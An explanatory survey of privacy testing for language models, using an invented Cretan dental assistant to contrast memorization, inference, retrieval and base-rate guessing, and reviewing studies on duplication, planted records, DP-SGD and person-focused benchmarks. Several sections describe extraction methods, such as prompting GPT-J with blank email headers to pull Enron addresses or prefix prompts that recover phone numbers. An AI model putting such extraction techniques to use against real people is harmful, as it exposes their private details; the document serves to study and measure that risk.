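# Measuring what language models reveal about ordinary people

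## What these tests measure

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers build one by running it over an enormous amount of existing text and adjusting it until its predictions improve. Most of that text is public, such as web pages and books, as Hartmann, Suri and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2023). In later stages of training, people write and rate sample answers so that the model learns to answer questions. Because web pages describe people, researchers test what a trained model discloses about named individuals. These tests are fairly easy to run on celebrities, whose lives are well documented. They are harder to run, and much harder to interpret, for ordinary people, meaning anyone who is not a public figure and has no encyclopedia entry.

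Personal facts get into training text without anyone intending it. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) traced how someone uploads information to a website, a web archive copies the site, dataset builders filter the archive, and developers train models on the result. Often the person described did not upload the information, and may not know about the upload or have agreed to it. When Hong and colleagues audited one such dataset, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, they found credit card and passport numbers and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images showed résumés. Text datasets have the same problem. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) searched the Pile, a widely used training dataset of 383 billion tokens, and corrected their counts by checking a sample by hand. They estimate that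 it contains about 12.6 million email addresses and 278,000 phone numbers in the ordinary North American format.

### Four ways to be right about a stranger

Eleni Vorrinaki, an invented person, is a dental assistant in Heraklion, the largest town in Crete, where she was born. Her name appears on four web pages: her clinic's staff list, the results of a charity run, a parish newsletter, and a local newspaper's item about a school reunion, which gives her birthplace. A tester asks a model to complete the sentence "Eleni Vorrinaki, a dental assistant in Heraklion, was born in", and the model produces "Heraklion". The model could have arrived at this correct answer in at least four ways.

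The model may have memorized the newspaper item. Memorization means that a model stores something specific from its training text and can reproduce it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures this with the probability a model assigns to a passage as the continuation of a text, which is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens in turn. If that probability is much higher than the model gives to comparable text it never saw, the model has memorized the passage. Extraction is narrower and means that someone gets the passage out by prompting. For one model tested on books, Cooper and colleagues found that a probability as low as 10<sup>-27</sup> could be evidence of memorization, although nobody could prompt the model often enough to see such a passage appear.

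A model can memorize a fact without memorizing its wording. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls this factual memorization, as distinct from verbatim memorization. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts that a model reveals only when the prompt repeats the text that preceded them in training from facts that it reveals in response to the person's name. If the name alone is enough to bring out a fact, the link between them is an association. The second distinction matters more to Vorrinaki because anyone who has met her can type her name, while few strangers will ever type the opening of the newspaper's paragraph.

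A model could also infer Heraklion without having seen any information about her. Her surname ends in -aki, the feminine form of an ending typical of Crete, and Heraklion is the island's largest town. Inference means working out a fact from cues without having stored it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) explains that a cue containing little information about a fact by itself can reveal that fact when combined with knowledge of how traits are distributed in the population. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) gave six models only the surnames of 10,000 Florida voters, 2,500 from each of four racial groups. The models named the voter's race correctly 58 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing. Accuracy held up for voters who had registered after the models' training ended and for artificial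 names that appear in no voter file, so the models did not need information about the individuals.

Models can also infer nationality from names. In Inoshita's *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini picked the right one of 99 nationalities about 76 percent of the time. The names came from a collection built on Wikipedia, so some of that success may come from memory of notable people. Neither experiment tested whether a model could identify a person's town. Getting from "Cretan" to "Heraklion" takes a further guess or another cue. Hartmann and colleagues describe how a model can combine two documents, one naming a student's professor and the other naming the professor's university, to answer correctly where the student studies. The reunion item might likewise name Vorrinaki's primary school, and another page might place that school in Heraklion.

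The model may also have ignored her name altogether. Many people who work in a town were born in it, so "Heraklion" is a sensible completion whatever name the sentence begins with. An answer that is right only because it is true of most people is a base-rate guess. One of Dasanaike's models, GPT-5.4 mini, did something similar when set to reason at length. It labelled 91 percent of a racially balanced sample White and got 33 percent right, compared with 73 percent with the reasoning switched off. In a town where 90 percent of residents are White, the same habit would have looked like skill. A model's default can also be an answer that is true of very few people. In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about non-existent people and got, with high confidence, answers such as "ambidextrous" for handedness, which would be wrong about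 nearly everyone.

The last possibility is that the assistant looked her up. Retrieval means finding a fact on the web while answering, rather than producing it from the trained model, so the fact need not have been in the model's training data. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes a case in which ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment buried in a web page's code.

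The answer alone doesn't show which of these routes produced it, as Hartmann and colleagues noted in 2023 and Staufer and colleagues note again for questions about named individuals. But a full date of birth has less than one chance in 35,000 of being right by luck, so if a model gives one correctly with no web access and no hint in the prompt, the date was very probably in its training data. A correct birthplace is weaker evidence because it is easier to guess.

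### Why the route matters

The route determines what Vorrinaki can do about the claim. If the assistant retrieved the newspaper item, she can ask the newspaper to take it down. If the model memorized the item, taking it down does not change the trained model. If the model inferred the claim from her surname, there is no record of her to delete. The route may still seem irrelevant to her at first. Staufer and colleagues argue that the harm often lies in attaching a claim to a named person, whether or not the claim is accurate, and the people in reports of chatbots giving out private phone numbers, such as Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke* (2026), did not much care how the number got there.

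To choose a fix, a developer needs to know how the model arrived at a personal detail. Removing personal details from the training text addresses memorization, but a model that guesses from surnames will still give the same answers. If the model looks details up, the developer needs to limit its search tool. A filter on the model's output can block an answer regardless of its source, but Hartmann and colleagues note that it prevents only the disclosure, because the information stays in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted.

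Regulators have a different problem, which is getting proof. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to see, correct and erase data about themselves. Staufer and colleagues observe that legal procedures often expect definite proof of what a system "knows", but a model's answers show at most that it connects a claim with a name, not where the connection came from. Who is responsible also depends on how the model got the information. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their medical records in LAION-5B, a large image dataset, and wanted them removed. One of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

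Researchers have not studied these routes equally. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on privacy in machine learning from the past decade and found that 92 percent dealt with either the memorization of training data or the use of cryptography to protect users' chats. The remaining 8 percent covered topics including inference and web search. Most available tests of what models reveal are therefore tests of memorization, even where the practical worry is something else.

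### Fame, mentions and sensitivity

How often people appear in training data doesn't always match how famous they are, and rare facts aren't necessarily private.

After the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, investigators published a large collection of its staff's email, and copies ended up in training data. Few of the people in the collection were ever famous, but an office worker who wrote or received a lot of email appears in it many times. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) prompted GPT-J-6B, a model trained on the Enron messages, 5,000 times with only a blank email header. On average across three runs, the replies contained 374 distinct addresses that occur in the Enron emails. This is real leakage about little-known people, but it is poor evidence about Vorrinaki, who appears on four pages, because repetition makes memorization more likely.

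The reverse case is a head of state whose name appears in millions of documents but whose childhood illness appears in one. Here it helps to count mentions of the person and the fact together, rather than all mentions of the person. Vorrinaki's name has four mentions, but her birthplace has one. Under a standard definition that follows this principle, a string is *k*-eidetic memorized if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most *k* training examples. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) explains that memorization is more serious when *k* is low, because every model should know a common word, while a name and phone number found in only a few documents are probably private.

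A fact that appears only once is probably more likely to be sensitive, but it isn't necessarily. Vorrinaki's time in the charity run may appear exactly once, and she would hardly mind a model repeating it. Sensitivity depends on what others can do with a fact, and even a trivial one can matter. Mireshghallah and Li point out that websites use pets' names to check identity when someone has forgotten a password. A test that asks for film stars' birthplaces uses famous people and facts that are widely repeated and harmless, so we can't tell from its score which of those properties produced the result.

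### The parts of a test

Every test of this kind has *subjects*, *facts*, a *probe*, *ground truth*, a *baseline* and a *counting rule*. Changing any of them may change the score, even if the model stays the same.

The subjects are the people the tester asks about. They are drawn from a list or other source, called the sampling frame, and the choice of frame can affect the results more than anything else. Dasanaike asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to infer Lebanese voters' religious sect from their names and localities. It correctly identified 97 percent of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34 percent of Greek Catholics, because Armenian names are distinctive and Greek Catholic names are not. Reporting either figure alone as the model's ability to identify "Lebanese voters" would be badly misleading.

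How well a model retains a fact about a person can depend partly on the kind of fact. *Hubble* (2025) trained models on text with planted biographies, so the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen. The models could retain one fact from a biography and lose another, and results differed between, for instance, occupations and email addresses. Subramani and colleagues found a similar unevenness in real web text. Given the words that preceded each item in the training data, Pythia-6.9b reproduced nearly 20 percent of email addresses exactly, but only about 3 percent of phone numbers in the ordinary format.

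The probe is the question or unfinished sentence that the tester gives the model, and the details it includes can greatly affect the result. In *Hubble*, when a biography had appeared 16 times in training, the model almost always got the missing fact right if the probe supplied the surrounding details, but did much worse if it supplied only the name. One problem is that a probe can contain its own answer. Many email addresses consist of the owner's name and employer, which often appear nearby in the text. Luo and colleagues therefore scored, from 0 to 1, how much of each address the prompt already gave away. For their largest model, the average was 0.90 where the model succeeded and 0.50 where it failed, and when they excluded prompts that gave away half or more, successes fell to nearly zero. Subramani and colleagues did not control for this, so some of the addresses they counted as repeated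 may be ones a reader could have worked out from the prompt.

The probe about Vorrinaki has the same defect. The tester called her "a dental assistant in Heraklion" to distinguish her from others with the same name, which revealed her town. Leaving out the town would remove the hint, but the model might then answer about someone else. Staufer and colleagues call this a trade-off between specificity and bias, and no probe seems to avoid it entirely.

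Ground truth is the verified fact that the tester compares with the model's answer. Without it, the tester can only count answers that look right, and models are good at producing those. *On the Privacy of LLMs* notes that a model asked to continue the words "please send an email to" will almost always produce something shaped like an address, whether or not the address exists. Ground truth can mean either what is true of the person or what was in the training text, and people easily confuse the two. Suppose the newspaper had misprinted Vorrinaki's birthplace as Chania. A model that repeated the error would fail a test against her birth certificate but pass a test of memorization. Residences and employers also change, so an answer that is wrong now may once have been correct.

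The baseline is the score that a model would reach with no information about the particular person. Cooper and colleagues show why one is needed. A model told to repeat a passage from its training data will do so, but it will repeat an unfamiliar passage just as readily. They also had the model OLMo 2 32B complete passages from Wikipedia and checked the next ten tokens. It reproduced 7.54 percent of the endings that had been in its training data and 1.84 percent of comparable endings that had not. So roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were just predictable prose. The equivalent test for Vorrinaki would be to invent fifty other dental assistants in Heraklion and see how often the model gives Heraklion as their birthplace too. If it does so for nearly all of them, its correct answer about her is no evidence that it has information about her.

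A test also needs a rule for what counts as a correct answer. If the answer is "Heraklion", for example, the rule determines whether "Crete" counts too. Subramani and colleagues report exact repetition, but also a score that gives partial credit based on how many characters would need changing, because a fragment can be revealing. The models repeated area codes about five times as often as whole phone numbers, and an area code indicates roughly where someone lives. The choice of rule can also affect whether a test detects any memorization at all. When the *Hubble* researchers planted Wikipedia passages in the training data of their 8-billion-parameter model, a measure based on the model's probabilities detected memorization with four copies of the passages, but a measure that required the model to reproduce the text detected none until there were 16.

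## How rarity in the training data affects what a model retains

Eleni Vorrinaki's birthplace appears on one web page, and a model trained on that page may not retain that fact. The research on this seems contradictory at first. According to a mathematical argument, a good learner must memorize things it has seen only once, yet models are bad at answering questions about rare facts.

### The effect of copies

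Developers usually remove identical web pages from training data, but the same quotation, paragraph or advertisement can still occur on thousands of different pages. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, used this variation to measure memorization. They took passages from the Pile and gave the opening of each one to the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on that dataset. They counted a passage as extractable if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly when choosing its most probable token at every step. A random sample would have contained almost no heavily repeated text, so they drew 1,000 passages for each range of copy counts, up to about 900 copies.

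The share of extractable passages rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added roughly the same amount. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. Giving the model a longer opening also raised the share. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33 percent of the passages after 50 tokens and 65 percent after 450. GPT-2 models, which had learned from different text, took the same test as a baseline. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of the successes were memorization rather than good prediction.

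Those percentages come from a sample deliberately weighted toward duplicated text, so they are a poor guide to how much typical text a model memorizes. When Carlini and colleagues drew passages at random, the largest model completed 7 percent of the endings even with 950 tokens of opening text, and a GPT-2 model completed 2 percent. They concluded that models of this size rarely memorize text that appears only once. The rare passages that the largest model did reproduce tended to be easy to complete.

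In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) had models generate text without a prompt. A sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. If a model replayed its training data at random, the ratio would be ten. They also compared two models trained on the web dataset C4, one with its repeated passages and one without. The model trained without them produced about 20 times less training text. Deduplication doesn't seem to harm a model's predictions, which *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found were as good as before or better. But it doesn't prevent all memorization. Carlini and colleagues found that it cut memorization of passages with fewer than 35 copies from 3.6 to 1.2 percent but did not help with passages that had more than about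 100, probably because some near-copies remained.

All of this evidence comes from models that are small by current standards, and Carlini and colleagues expected larger ones to memorize passages repeated only a handful of times. Natural duplicates also make it hard to isolate the effect of repetition. A passage with 500 copies is often a software licence or boilerplate, so it differs from a newspaper item about a school reunion in more than its copy count.

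### Choosing the number of copies

Planted records avoid that problem, because the tester decides how often each one appears. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used them to test fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Their dataset had 75,000 examples. In 35,000 of them the task was to list the personal details in a passage, and the rest were news classification and MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each with some text leading up to it, and repeated each record 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. After training, they gave the model the leading text and checked whether it produced the address or number.

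Each of four models was trained in three ways: with ordinary training, with gradient clipping, and with DP-SGD. Gradient clipping limits how much any single example can change the model's weights. DP-SGD also adds random noise to the clipped updates, which mathematically guarantees a limit on how much one example can influence the finished model. This guarantee is called differential privacy. The table gives the percentage of records extracted.

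| Model | Training | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 64.4 | 94.7 | 100 |
| | Clipping | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 38.7 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary | 0.8 | 9.1 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 100 |
| | Clipping | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 40.8 | 93.0 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 61.7 |
| | Clipping | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 83.3 |
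| VaultGemma-1B | Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 45.8 |
| | Clipping | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 45.0 |
| All four | DP-SGD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each column contains different records, so the 50-copy records might just have been easier to learn. Noor and colleagues ruled this out for Gemma-2-2B by retraining it with the same 50 records at different frequencies. Extraction rose from zero with one copy to 36 percent with five and 90 percent with ten.

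Models can leak records that appear only once in the training data, despite the zeros in the one-copy column. In a separate audit, Noor and colleagues chose each model's training settings based on how well the model performed its tasks after training. With ordinary training under those settings, Gemma-3-1B leaked 29.8 percent of the records that appeared once, although the figure varied widely between runs, and VaultGemma-1B leaked 4.4 percent. With ten copies, both leaked more than 93 percent. These two models looked safest in the table but were among the leakiest in the audit, so no fixed number of copies marks the point where leakage starts.

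DP-SGD protected the data in both experiments, but the added noise greatly reduced accuracy. LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy on MNLI was 80.7 percent with clipping alone and 47.4 percent with noise added. VaultGemma-1B's fell from 63.9 to 32.4 percent, which is no better than guessing among the task's three answers. The formal guarantee covers the influence of a single example, so it weakens when one person's phone number appears in 50 examples. The models leaked nothing at 50 copies in these experiments, but a stronger attack might succeed.

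None of these thresholds applies directly to Vorrinaki, because her newspaper item is one page among billions. A planted record was one of roughly 83,000 examples, and the model went through all of them three times.

### Why a learner would memorize something it saw once

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that for some kinds of data a learner cannot reach the lowest possible error unless it memorizes single examples. His theorem concerns classification, in which a learner studies labelled examples and then has to label new ones. The argument goes like this:

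1. The data fall into many subgroups, such as bird species photographed from particular angles. A few subgroups are common and a great many are rare. The learner does not know in advance how common each one is.
2. In a sample of *n* examples, many subgroups therefore turn up exactly once. Call these examples singletons.
3. The rest of the sample does not reveal a singleton's label, because its subgroup is unlike the others. The learner can get it right only by fitting that one example individually.
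4. Fitting it is worthwhile if the subgroup makes up about 1/*n* of all data, because more of its members will probably come along later. If the subgroup is far rarer than that, fitting it gains almost nothing.
5. A single example does not show how rare its subgroup is. To get the benefit where there is one, the learner has to fit the worthless singletons as well.

The theorem puts a price on failing to do so. In the version for singletons,

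expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong).

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subgroup, given that it appeared exactly once in the sample. If α stands for a subgroup's frequency and E for an average over the possible frequencies, then

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)<sup>n−1</sup>] / E[α(1 − α)<sup>n−1</sup>].

For each subgroup, the proof multiplies the chance that the learner is wrong about it by how often it will come up, then adds the results. Each singleton that the learner gets wrong adds τ₁ to this total, and the learner cannot offset that by doing better on other subgroups.

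Failing to fit singletons, the examples that are the only ones from their subgroup, adds much error only if the data have a long tail of rare subgroups. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subgroups, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples are singletons, and each one the learner gets wrong adds at least 0.47/*n* to its error, where *n* is the number of examples. A learner that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible. If hardly any subgroups have a frequency near 1/*n*, this added error nearly disappears.

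Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved a similar result for a task closer to language modelling than labelling is, a simplified version of predicting the next symbol in a sequence. In their setting, each example mixes useful information with irrelevant detail, and a learner that has seen only one example from a subgroup cannot tell them apart. Any learner close to the best possible accuracy must therefore store nearly everything about a large share of these single examples, including the irrelevant parts. Brown and colleagues point out that this material is the most likely to be sensitive. By the same logic, a model trained on one item about Vorrinaki has no way to determine whether her birthplace will ever help it predict another text.

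I would not rely too heavily on these proofs. They describe what the best possible learner must do, and a real language model may fall well short of that. Brown and colleagues assume that the subgroups are independent, which they call a significant simplification for natural language. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, calls it unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. A proof that the model contains the information also does not show that anyone can extract it.

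### Why models still fail on rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that models struggle with rare facts, even though they should do reasonably well if good learners memorize examples they see only once. For each of thousands of trivia questions, such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

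People who could read the relevant background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a set of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had lost many documents but barely changed on those that had lost only a few, because the first model had already failed most of them. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, they estimated that matching human accuracy on rare facts would take more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters.

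The two findings are compatible because a text can leave a trace in a model's probabilities even if the model can't reproduce the text from its opening words. A model can also reproduce a text without being able to answer a question about a name in it, because answering requires associating the name with other information.

Noor and colleagues' experiment shows that a trace of a record in a model is weak evidence that the model will reproduce it. They took scores used to detect whether a record was in the training data and tested them on pairs of planted records, one that the model reproduced and one that it did not. The best score ranked the pairs correctly 69 percent of the time. Another, which is very good at recognizing training data in general, was right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

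A model can reproduce a text from its training data and still fail to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the models could reproduce the training text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the questions correctly. More repetition did not help, even when a model was trained on every biography 1,350 times. Accuracy rose to 96.6 percent when each person had five biographies, worded differently and with their sentences in shuffled order.

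To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each fact from the model's internal state at successive points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only 2 percent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to about 100 percent. The model had linked the employer to the combination of preceding details, such as the birth date and university, and hardly at all to the person. With varied biographies, the classifier could read all six facts almost as soon as the name had appeared. Birth dates were a partial exception in the single-biography case. The model answered 33 percent of questions about them correctly, and they were the only fact that always came straight after the name.

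Identical copies of a passage make it easier for a model to recite, while varied retellings teach the model to connect a fact with a name. Filters for repeated text mainly remove identical copies, so if three newspapers each described Vorrinaki's childhood in Heraklion in their own words, all three accounts would probably stay in the training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave only some of the invented people varied biographies, accuracy also improved for those with a single biography, as though the model had learned a general way to connect facts with names. Real training data contain plenty of varied text about celebrities, so the 9.7 percent may understate how accurately a commercial model can answer questions about an obscure person.

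Large recent models show the same split between encoding a fact and being able to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model usually produced it when given the article's text up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently phrased questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning at length first. The gap between popular and obscure facts was only a few percentage points in how often these models had encoded them, but often more than 25 points in how often they could recall them. When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had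 encoded but could not recall directly.

That makes the estimate of 10<sup>18</sup> parameters look too pessimistic. It also matters for privacy testing, because a test that asks one short question and treats a wrong answer as proof that the model lacks a fact will miss facts that a better question or more reasoning would bring out. However, the obscure facts in this experiment come from Wikipedia articles that few people visit. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia in training data, and other sites copy it, so Calderon and colleagues give no estimate of how much a model encodes about someone with four web pages and no Wikipedia article.

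The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) collects several explanations for why rare facts are hard to retrieve from a model. A rare fact adjusts the weights only occasionally during training, and later updates from common text can overwrite it. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split unusual names into many fragments, which would affect "Vorrinaki" more than "Smith". Later training can also reward a model for hedging on obscure questions. Even when a model retains a rare fact, the prompt may need to closely resemble the training text in which the fact first appeared.

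Badhe and colleagues also write that rare training examples are the most susceptible to verbatim leakage. If "rare" means few copies, the duplication experiments show the opposite. The claim makes more sense as a version of Feldman's point that when a model gets a rare example right, memorization is more likely to be the reason, since nothing else in the data would have supplied the answer.

In Feldman's argument, a learner has memorized an example if it produces the right label when it receives the same input again. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is continuing the newspaper's sentence from its opening. The argument does not extend to answering "Where was Eleni Vorrinaki born?", which is a different input. Allen-Zhu and Li found that fitting the sentence does not guarantee that a model can answer the question.

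### Counting mentions of a person

To measure how rare a person is in the training data, a tester has to count mentions of them, which requires a dataset that is open to inspection. The simplest method is to search for the name as an exact string. For datasets of hundreds of gigabytes, researchers build a suffix array, an index of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "Eleni Vorrinaki" are then next to each other in the index, so they are quick to count.

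The result is a count of a name, which can be higher or lower than a count of the person. It is too high if other people share the name, or if ten sites carry copies of one page. It is too low if some pages write "E. Vorrinaki", use the Greek alphabet or give a married name. It also misses every sentence that calls her "she", though those sentences may contribute less in training, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that replacing pronouns with full names made facts easier to extract.

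Kandpal and colleagues used a more refined method, entity linking, in their work on rare facts. A program matches phrases in each document to the people, places or things they refer to and records an identifier for each from a reference database, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The databases were DBpedia, which is built from Wikipedia, and Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project. Someone with no entry in either has no identifier, so the method fails for most of the people this kind of testing is meant to protect. Kandpal and colleagues also discarded any question for which they found no relevant documents, on the reasonable assumption that the linker had made a mistake, but for an ordinary person the true count could well be zero.

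Their results support counting the documents that mention the person and the fact together. Across all questions, the number of documents mentioning the subject predicted accuracy fairly well. But that number did not predict accuracy on questions where the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. Nearly all ordinary people fall in that range, so counting mentions of their names alone is of little use for predicting what a model retains about them.

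Even a joint count is a rough measure. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents their method had selected and found that only 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27 percent contained something relevant. Vorrinaki's clinic is in Heraklion, so its staff list probably has her name and the town on the same page. The method would count that page as evidence of her birthplace, although it gives only her workplace.

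When a model's training data are secret, testers have to use an open dataset to estimate how often a fact or person appears in them. Kandpal and colleagues did this for GPT-3 by scaling up counts from a smaller collection of web pages. This is reasonable for trivia, because the open datasets they compared ranked the questions by frequency in much the same order, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. It is less reliable for a person who appears on only four pages, because one dataset may include a newspaper site that mentions them and another may leave it out.

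## Tests built on people with public records

Most tests of what models reveal about people use subjects whose lives are already on the public record, because testers need to know the right answers to their questions. A tester can look up Barack Obama's birthplace on Wikipedia, but would have to get Eleni Vorrinaki's from her or from the archive of a local newspaper.

### Why testers choose famous people

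Wikidata stores each fact as a subject, a property and a value, such as "Simone de Beauvoir, place of birth, Paris." A program can turn thousands of these facts into questions and check a model's answers against them.

Researchers can also publish tests that use famous people. A public dataset of private people's birthplaces and employers would itself be a leak, and developers might train later models on it. For this reason, Chen, Mendes and colleagues (2023) used public figures from Wikipedia in *Can Language Models Be Instructed to Protect Personal Information?* They concede that this makes their benchmark, PrivQA, "slightly less realistic", but it lets other researchers repeat the experiments without exposing anyone.

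Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces particular information, without retraining it from scratch. Testing an unlearning method requires facts that the model definitely has. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses celebrities because nearly every model has plenty of information about them. *Learning to Refuse* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues) runs a similar test on a much larger group of 2,492 people, but these also came from Wikipedia.

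### Keeping only the questions a model can answer

Jin and colleagues started with the polling company YouGov's ranking of the most famous people of all time. They matched the names to Wikipedia articles and kept the 200 people whose articles had the most page views, including the novelist Stephen King. GPT-4 then wrote questions and answers based on the articles. Jin and colleagues tested LLaMA3 8B on the questions and threw out those it failed.

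The benchmark has 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 trick questions. The trick questions are meant to draw out facts the model appears to have forgotten, for example by offering multiple-choice answers, switching to another language, or describing the person and asking for the name. Another 11,379 probes cover related facts that the model should keep. For example, a model made to forget Stephen King should no longer name the author of *The Shining* but should still name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film.

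This filter makes the benchmark unsuitable for estimating how much a model knows. Before any unlearning, the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA3 8B scored 76.4 out of 100 on the direct questions, and the smaller Phi-3 Mini scored 47.4. The score measures how much of the reference answer appears in the model's reply. Phi-3 Mini may well know less, but the test also favored LLaMA3 because it included only questions LLaMA3 had already passed. For the same reason, 76.4 overstates what LLaMA3 knows even about those 200 celebrities.

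Jin and colleagues also found that three models reproduced text from the Wikipedia articles about the 200 celebrities better than text from little-read Wikipedia articles. So the results may not carry over to obscure people who have an article, let alone people without one.

### Less protection for less famous people

PrivQA covers people with a wider range of fame and tests whether a model will withhold information when told to. The instruction protects either a group of people, such as citizens of Italy, or a type of information, such as locations or family relationships, and the model should answer all other questions. Chen and colleagues took most of the 4,678 text questions from two existing trivia collections and generated the rest from Wikidata with 23 templates. Typical questions ask for the name of Rosa Brooks's mother or James Cook's military rank. Another 2,000 questions involve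 images.

A model could protect everyone by refusing every question, so the scoring has to penalize unnecessary refusals:

protection score = 2 / (1/sensitivity + 1/specificity).

Sensitivity is the share of protected questions that the model declines to answer, and specificity is the share of other questions that it answers. The harmonic mean of the two stays low if either is low. A model with 20 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity scores about 33 percent, whereas an ordinary average would be 55 percent.

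Chen and colleagues sorted the protected people by monthly Wikipedia page views. With GPT-3.5, sensitivity fell from about 80 percent for the most viewed people to 20 percent for the least viewed. With GPT-4, it fell from 100 to 60 percent. They suggest that the less popular people appear too rarely in the training data. A model told to protect Italians has to recognize that someone is Italian, which is easier for a famous footballer than for a minor one.

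This is bad news for people like Vorrinaki, who would be off the low end of the scale. But sensitivity counts only refusals, and a model that fails to withhold an obscure person's birthplace may give the wrong town. As fame decreases, a model could become less likely both to refuse and to have anything correct to disclose, and the sensitivity figures don't show the net effect.

### Unknown subjects and unchecked answers

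OpenAI has its own benchmark of this kind, PersonQA, and reports the results in system cards, its published reports on model safety testing. In the system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) describes PersonQA as a set of questions and "publicly available facts about people". OpenAI doesn't explain who the people are or how it chose them. GPT-4.5 answered 78 percent of the questions correctly and made up answers to 19 percent, compared with 28 and 52 percent for GPT-4o. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, published two months later, OpenAI (2025) reported 59 percent correct and 33 percent made up for o3, and 47 and 16 percent for the older o1. OpenAI explains that o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong.

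These results are useful for comparing models on one fixed set of questions, but what a score of 59 percent means depends on whether the subjects are heads of state or provincial mayors. OpenAI built PersonQA to detect made-up answers, so a correct fact about a person counts as a success, though it might count as a leak in a privacy test.

Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, asked for details that people have more reason to protect. Whiteout is a tool that trains a model to replace someone's real details with invented ones. To show the need for it, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 for the birthdays, email addresses and home addresses of 28 public figures in seven categories, including actors, technology executives and federal judges. They used ten prompts written by GPT-4o-mini and told Llama not to search the internet. They report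 leakage rates of 100 percent for birthdays, 58 percent for email addresses and 54 percent for home addresses.

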